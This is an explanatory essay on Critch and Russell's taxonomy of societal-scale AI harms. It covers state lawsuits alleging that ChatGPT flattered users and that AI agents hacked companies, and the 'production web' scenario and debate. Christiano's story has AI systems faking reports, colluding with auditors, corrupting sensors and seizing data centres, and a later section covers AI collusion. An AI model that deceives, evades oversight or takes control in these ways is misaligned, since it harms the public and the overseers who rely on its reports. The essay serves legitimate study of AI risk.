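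Its main technical remedy is *program obfuscation*. Suppose researchers want to release a tool that describes pictures, but do not want strangers to use it to study individuals. Even if they leave pictures of people out of the training data, the tool might learn to describe people anyway. The researchers can instead add a filter that checks each picture first and rejects those that show people. A hacker could remove the filter and run the rest, so the researchers scramble the whole program. It still gives the same answers, but nobody can take it apart. Cryptographers have developed a theoretical basis for this, called indistinguishability obfuscation, which was too inefficient for practical use when Critch and Russell wrote. Even a perfect version would not stop criminals who can train a similar tool themselves.

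The same techniques might keep AI weapons from states without strong laboratories of their own. For more capable states, Critch and Russell look for ways to make war less attractive, and admit that this "may be a long shot". They start with a cooperative video game in which Alice can see the goal but has no controller, while Bob has the controller but does not know the goal. An AI mediator called Medi suggests messages for Alice to send, though she can also write her own. The team's score is Bob's score in the game minus a penalty for the messages Alice wrote, so Medi does well by suggesting messages that convey what she means. In the next version, Alice and Bob have separate goals, and Medi can offer them a contract that takes effect if both accept.

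Only the second version is relevant to war, because in the first the players want the same thing. Critch and Russell also propose rules for sharing control of powerful AI systems, but these face a problem the two had found in 2017, that a deal can look good to both sides beforehand and still treat one of them badly.

### The ChatGPT lawsuits

It can be hard to establish whether a harm is Type 3 or Type 4, as a set of recent lawsuits illustrates. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in their own state courts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that they allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or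 others. The courts don't have to decide whether these harms are societal-scale, but the tree applies only if they are. Critch and Russell count harm to individuals as societal-scale when it is "sufficiently widespread", but they don't give a threshold.

If the allegations meet that condition, the first two questions are easy to answer. OpenAI is a single company, and the states put ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market at nearly half, so its makers could hardly have expected a small impact. The next question is whether they expected a substantial risk to society. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states say the harms were foreseeable and the company undermined safety for profit. OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. In a fuller statement printed in *Eight States Sue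 OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it calls these protections "industry-leading" and adds that no system can be perfect.

If OpenAI believed that its safeguards had made the remaining risk small, any harm was worse than expected. If it knew that the risk was substantial and released the product anyway, the harm belongs to Type 4. Proof that the harm was foreseeable would not show which type applies, because a company can fail to foresee what it should have foreseen. Florida sued in June, and its Attorney General's Office alleges more directly, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, that the company "knowingly released" ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. If Florida can prove that, and the risks were substantial, the case is Type 4.

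The complaints also make it unclear whose expectations count, because the tree assumes that all the creators have the same ones. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes claims that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had pointed to dangers that the company failed to address, so some employees may have expected harm while the leadership did not. The states also present the models' flattery as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent, but a model could learn to flatter from users' approval without anyone wanting it to, as the email assistant learned to make people nervous.

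A single lawsuit can involve several types of harm. The states also complain about AI agents that hacked other companies, including one that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in an incident discovered in July. If OpenAI did not expect an agent to have any large effect on the outside world, the hacking would be closer to Type 2, which includes laboratory leaks.

The case also shows a problem with the name of Type 4, "willful indifference". A company that expects a substantial risk, works hard to reduce it and then releases its product without wishing anyone harm still falls under this type, because the classification doesn't depend on how much care the company took. For example, if an executive who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk thinks their company's systems add substantially to that risk, any unintended societal harm from those systems is Type 4, however good the safeguards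 are.

### Makers, misusers and the catch-all

A similar mismatch affects weaponization. The questions are about what a technology's creators intended, but the discussion of Type 5 is largely about people who misuse what others created. If a company builds delivery drones in good faith and a gang loads them with explosives, the answer to question 4 is that the creators intended no harm. The sorting would stop before that question, at Type 2 or Type 3, depending on how large an effect the company expected. TASRA lists the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype" as an example of Type 2.

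One could save the scheme by treating the gang as the creator of a new, modified system. That works for reprogrammed drones, but not for someone who uses an unmodified chatbot to plan a crime. It also leaves out the original company, even though only that company can apply obfuscation before release.

A different problem with Type 1 is that it combines cases that need different remedies. Types 2 to 6 all presuppose a responsible group, so Critch and Russell call Type 1 a "hedge" in case those types do not cover everything. The first question makes the list complete by sending every case without such a group to Type 1, but Type 1 does not separate them by what the makers knew. Ten firms that each ignore a danger they understand are classed with ten firms that could not have foreseen it, although the first ten need a reason to stop and the others need information. This is a notable gap because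 the paper's main addition to earlier work is its treatment of harm from many parties at once.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, organises the risks differently. It is a database of risks drawn from dozens of existing frameworks, including TASRA, and it sorts them separately by subject and by cause. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system brought about the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The Repository has catch-alls too, but they are split across these three questions, each of which allows the answer "other".

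The causal scheme easily classifies the drone harm as caused by a human, intentionally, and after deployment, no matter who built the drones. But the scheme counts an outcome as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, so it groups a company that knowingly tolerates harm with a terrorist, while TASRA separates them. If the cause in question is OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, switching schemes would not settle that argument either, because it is about what the company expected.

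Risto Uuk and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of large-scale risk, including harm to democracy, the economy, the environment and security. They list 50 sources of risk separately, so one source can contribute to several harms. Their categories can overlap, and they give regulators more detail than TASRA does about what might be damaged. But a review of published papers can include only dangers that someone has already described, whereas TASRA's tree would have a place for new ones, though it wouldn't help anyone identify them.

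## The production web: the story, the objections and later evidence

The *production web* is Critch's main example of how AI could end human life with nobody in particular to blame. In the story, automated companies supply one another and can do without people. Critch has told several versions of it since 2020, and other researchers have argued at length about whether it makes sense.

### From autonomous corporations to a closed loop

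The idea begins in ARCHES's discussion of economic displacement. In its scenario, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more efficient, and these companies later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some group of them could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would have nothing left to trade for influence over it. Critch and Krueger argue that this machine economy could be prepotent as a whole. Its waste and resource use would endanger people unless the leading corporations agreed to provide something like social assistance and environmental protection.

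Critch told the story at length on 31 March 2021 in a post on the forum LessWrong, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" here means that several powerful actors exist, not one. Critch and Russell retold it in TASRA two years later as a case of Type 1 harm. The mechanism has six steps:

1. *Useful automation.* Competing firms sell "management assistant" software that studies a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. One company adapts it for engineering, which includes improving the software itself.
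2. *Pressure to remove people.* Companies that insist on human staff cannot match their rivals' prices, so almost all of them automate fully or close. Meanwhile goods get cheaper, living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.
3. *Trade among automated firms.* Automated companies negotiate faster than human ones, so they prefer to deal with one another.
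4. *A closed loop.* Companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Between them they need nothing from outside.
5. *Lost bargaining power.* The companies can now do without people as workers or customers. Auditors find no records they can read, and board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone is sure, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them.
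6. *Depletion.* Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run short, because machines can manage without them.

The 2021 version of the story ended with human extinction. In the 2023 version, even an orderly shutdown would bring decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. The other possibilities are that humanity goes to war with the companies or dies before anyone organises a defence.

Critch and Russell offer comparisons to make this easier to believe. Algal blooms live on sunlight and seawater, without human involvement, and sometimes poison swimmers. People built the fossil fuel industry but now find it hard to regulate. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. Each comparison supports one part of the story, but none shows people building something self-sufficient and then being unable to live without it. Oil companies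 still need workers and customers, and nobody depends on algal blooms.

### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Critch tells the story four times in his 2021 post, with different details each time. In one version managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, until stricter countries relax their own rules or fall behind.

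The fourth version takes only about two years. A firm releases bargaining software to promote a digital currency, and developers use the software to build organisations that run without staff, dozens of which exist by day 60. The organisations win the public over with free houses, and by the second year some of them are covering the Earth with factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more a day until its resources run out.

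Critch calls the competition behind all these versions a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP), a process among many agents that tends to play out in much the same way no matter which agent carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead along the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend to leave.

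Competition keeps the economy on course in a similar way, by rewarding faster production and eliminating slower production, including human labour. Aligning or shutting down one company may therefore achieve little, because another will take its place. Critch recommends both reducing the competitive pressure and giving every agent strong preferences against marginalising humans. He admits that someone would first have to work out how much pressure is tolerable. He does not think all RAAPs are bad, and he endorses a proposal to use market-like competition to supply AI regulation.

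War can also follow this pattern. Suppose two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons and threaten total retaliation against any attack. A false alarm could then kill everyone, whether the response is launched by a machine or by human officers acting on its advice. Better detectors would make such an accident less likely, but the danger also comes from the policy of answering threats with threats.

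The four versions of the story show only that Critch can reach the same ending by different routes. They all assume that the most efficient way of doing business wins quickly. One commenter on the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation.

### Where would an aligned company go wrong?

Paul Christiano made the most probing objection in the comments. A company whose AI does what its shareholders want will also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it can. Christiano asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders. People mostly invest and produce to get other things they want, and a faithful AI would do the same on their behalf and then hand over the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, it would explain the danger to its board and work as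 hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

Critch answered with a story about the board. At first the automated chief executive meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without consulting them, even though it warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely. Every board wants the other boards to stop doing this, but they cannot reach an agreement. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it unsafe to treat a very high degree as perfect. He noted that small shortfalls can accumulate, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1.

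Christiano replied that this chief executive is simply misaligned. He said that a system that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He also thought the story contradicted Critch's argument that companies would solve single/single alignment for commercial reasons, because the companies in it adopt less faithful systems for their greater capability. Critch responded that companies will make their systems reliable enough to give each stakeholder a competitive advantage, which is a lower standard than keeping humanity alive. That removes the contradiction, but it means the systems in the story are not aligned in Christiano's sense.

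The two men also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people in a competitive world. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. In his example, the average saver reinvests 99% of their income, while one group reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is even smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, because the group's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and it keeps 69% of its original share.

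This calculation covers what owners spend on themselves, but not the losses from slowing every decision so that a board can follow it, which might be much larger. Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a real advantage early on. He imagined a subculture that cares mainly about power and whose AI does exactly what its members want. Other groups would copy it or invest in it to keep up, and its members would cooperate easily because their aims were simple and shared.

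Christiano asked for a concrete case of such cooperation. Competition would favour an American manufacturer that sold its know-how to Chinese rivals over one that gave it away. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But any two companies could make that deal, whatever their goals, so it does not explain why firms indifferent to people would cooperate better than others.

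Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would intervene. He argued that a few great powers and their allies control a large share of the world economy and already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they and everyone else were about to die, and the powers are few enough to bargain with one another. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. One commenter replied with a version of the automated war in which the advisers are honest but incompetent at military bargaining, and leaders trust them because they have done well at other things. Shulman doubted that AI powerful enough to be given such authority would be so bad at forecasting the result.

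### Christiano's rival story

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, machine-learning systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons in a boom that soon becomes too complicated for people to follow. People can't judge the systems' plans, so they judge the results. In early scandals, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory colludes with its auditors to invent revenue. People respond by penalising systems for any fraud that later comes to light. They also add cameras and sensors, and auditors to check the auditors.

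These measures work for years, but they train the systems to make sure nothing ever looks wrong. In the end the machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the reports remain excellent. In the story, alignment is harder and society handles AI more competently than Christiano expected, and he did not present it as his forecast.

In both stories, factories build parts for other factories, nobody understands the economy, and no country dares to stop while its rivals continue. But Christiano insisted in the comments that every machine in his story is individually misaligned. Each one pursues outcomes that people will approve of in hindsight, whether or not people get what they want. The remedy in his story is therefore to build machines with different aims, while the boards in Critch's story need an agreement that would let them all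 slow down.

Critch and Christiano both expect competition to drive automation, and both think better alignment and better cooperation would help. Christiano also believes AI creates existential risks beyond misalignment. They disagree about whether systems that serve their owners well could still produce this particular catastrophe, and about how much protecting people puts a company or country at a competitive disadvantage. This affects what they think new researchers should work on. Critch did not want Christiano to give up alignment, but he thought a newcomer would do more good by working on bargaining and shared governance. Christiano thought direct work on alignment was the easiest way to reduce the danger. Vanessa Kosoy added that people with aligned AI could ask it to design the methods of cooperation.

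Rohin Shah discussed both stories in his newsletter and found them similar and plausible. He thought each depended on both a failure of intent alignment and a failure of coordination, so fixing either would make the story much less likely. Critch agreed. Shah guessed that one more technical researcher would do more good on intent alignment, although he thought the researcher's own interests mattered more than the choice of field. If both failures are necessary, the choice of which to work on depends on which is easier to prevent and which one companies and governments would neglect.

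### Culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including Critch's ARCHES co-author David Krueger, extend the argument beyond companies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because these systems need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Voting and boycotts also give people influence, but much of their influence comes, unnoticed, from the need for their work.

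States that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if most tax revenue comes from AI companies. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, but automated forces would weaken that check. Ideologies that destroyed their followers have tended to die out with them, but this limit on culture disappears if AI systems can spread ideas without human followers.

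These changes reinforce one another. If the state taxes automated companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people remain wealthy but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. In this account, the process can begin without a self-sufficient group of companies, and people could lose most of their influence while still working and shopping.

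Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems is not enough, since the drift can continue while each system follows its local instructions. Christiano's reply to Critch applies here too: an AI that follows its instructions while its owner loses everything is not doing what the owner wants. That reply is harder to apply to the state, because a government's AI might serve officials faithfully after they no longer needed the public, and the citizens who suffered would not be its users.

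Such accounts also need AI to keep improving for long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It finds that they all assume, explicitly or implicitly, that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power.

### Critch's later view

By October 2024 Critch had become much more pessimistic. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put the chance of human extinction through AI at about 85%. He gave 35% to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work humans can. The other 50% was for what he called *industrial dehumanisation*, in which people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually hand the economy over to it. He expected the decisive developments in that process mostly between 2030 and 2040,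 and the last human deaths between 2040 and 2050. In the 2021 comments he had given at least 10% to a race in which rival cultures gradually gave up control until humanity died out, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power. The categories are not quite the same, but both estimates rose steeply.

He also changed his explanation. In the 2021 story, the boards wanted to stop but could not. By 2024, Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls *successionism*, and to gain power as the economy changed. The AI might obey these people perfectly. This gives a possible answer to Christiano's question, because an aligned company could let humanity die if its owners did not mind. It also makes the story depend on the views of a minority. Critch estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%,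 were willing to cause human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues and did not report a survey.

As a remedy, he chose to strengthen industries that serve humans and not machines, such as agriculture, education and especially healthcare, so that powerful businesses would have an interest in keeping people alive. He co-founded a company that uses AI to collect patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments. On the Alignment Forum, where the essay appeared as *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, one commenter asked how these industries could keep their political protection without economic or military power. Critch replied that, almost by definition, humans must keep some power over machines to survive, and that he gave them about a 15% chance of succeeding.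 Another commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. On that view, the harder task is to convince them that the danger is real and get them to agree on what to do about it.

### Conflict and collusion among AI systems

Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), sort failures among AI systems into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete. The production web combines conflict and collusion, since the boards cannot agree to slow down while their companies cooperate too well. Tools that help AI systems reach agreements might therefore help the boards resolve their conflict, but also worsen the collusion by helping the companies exclude people.
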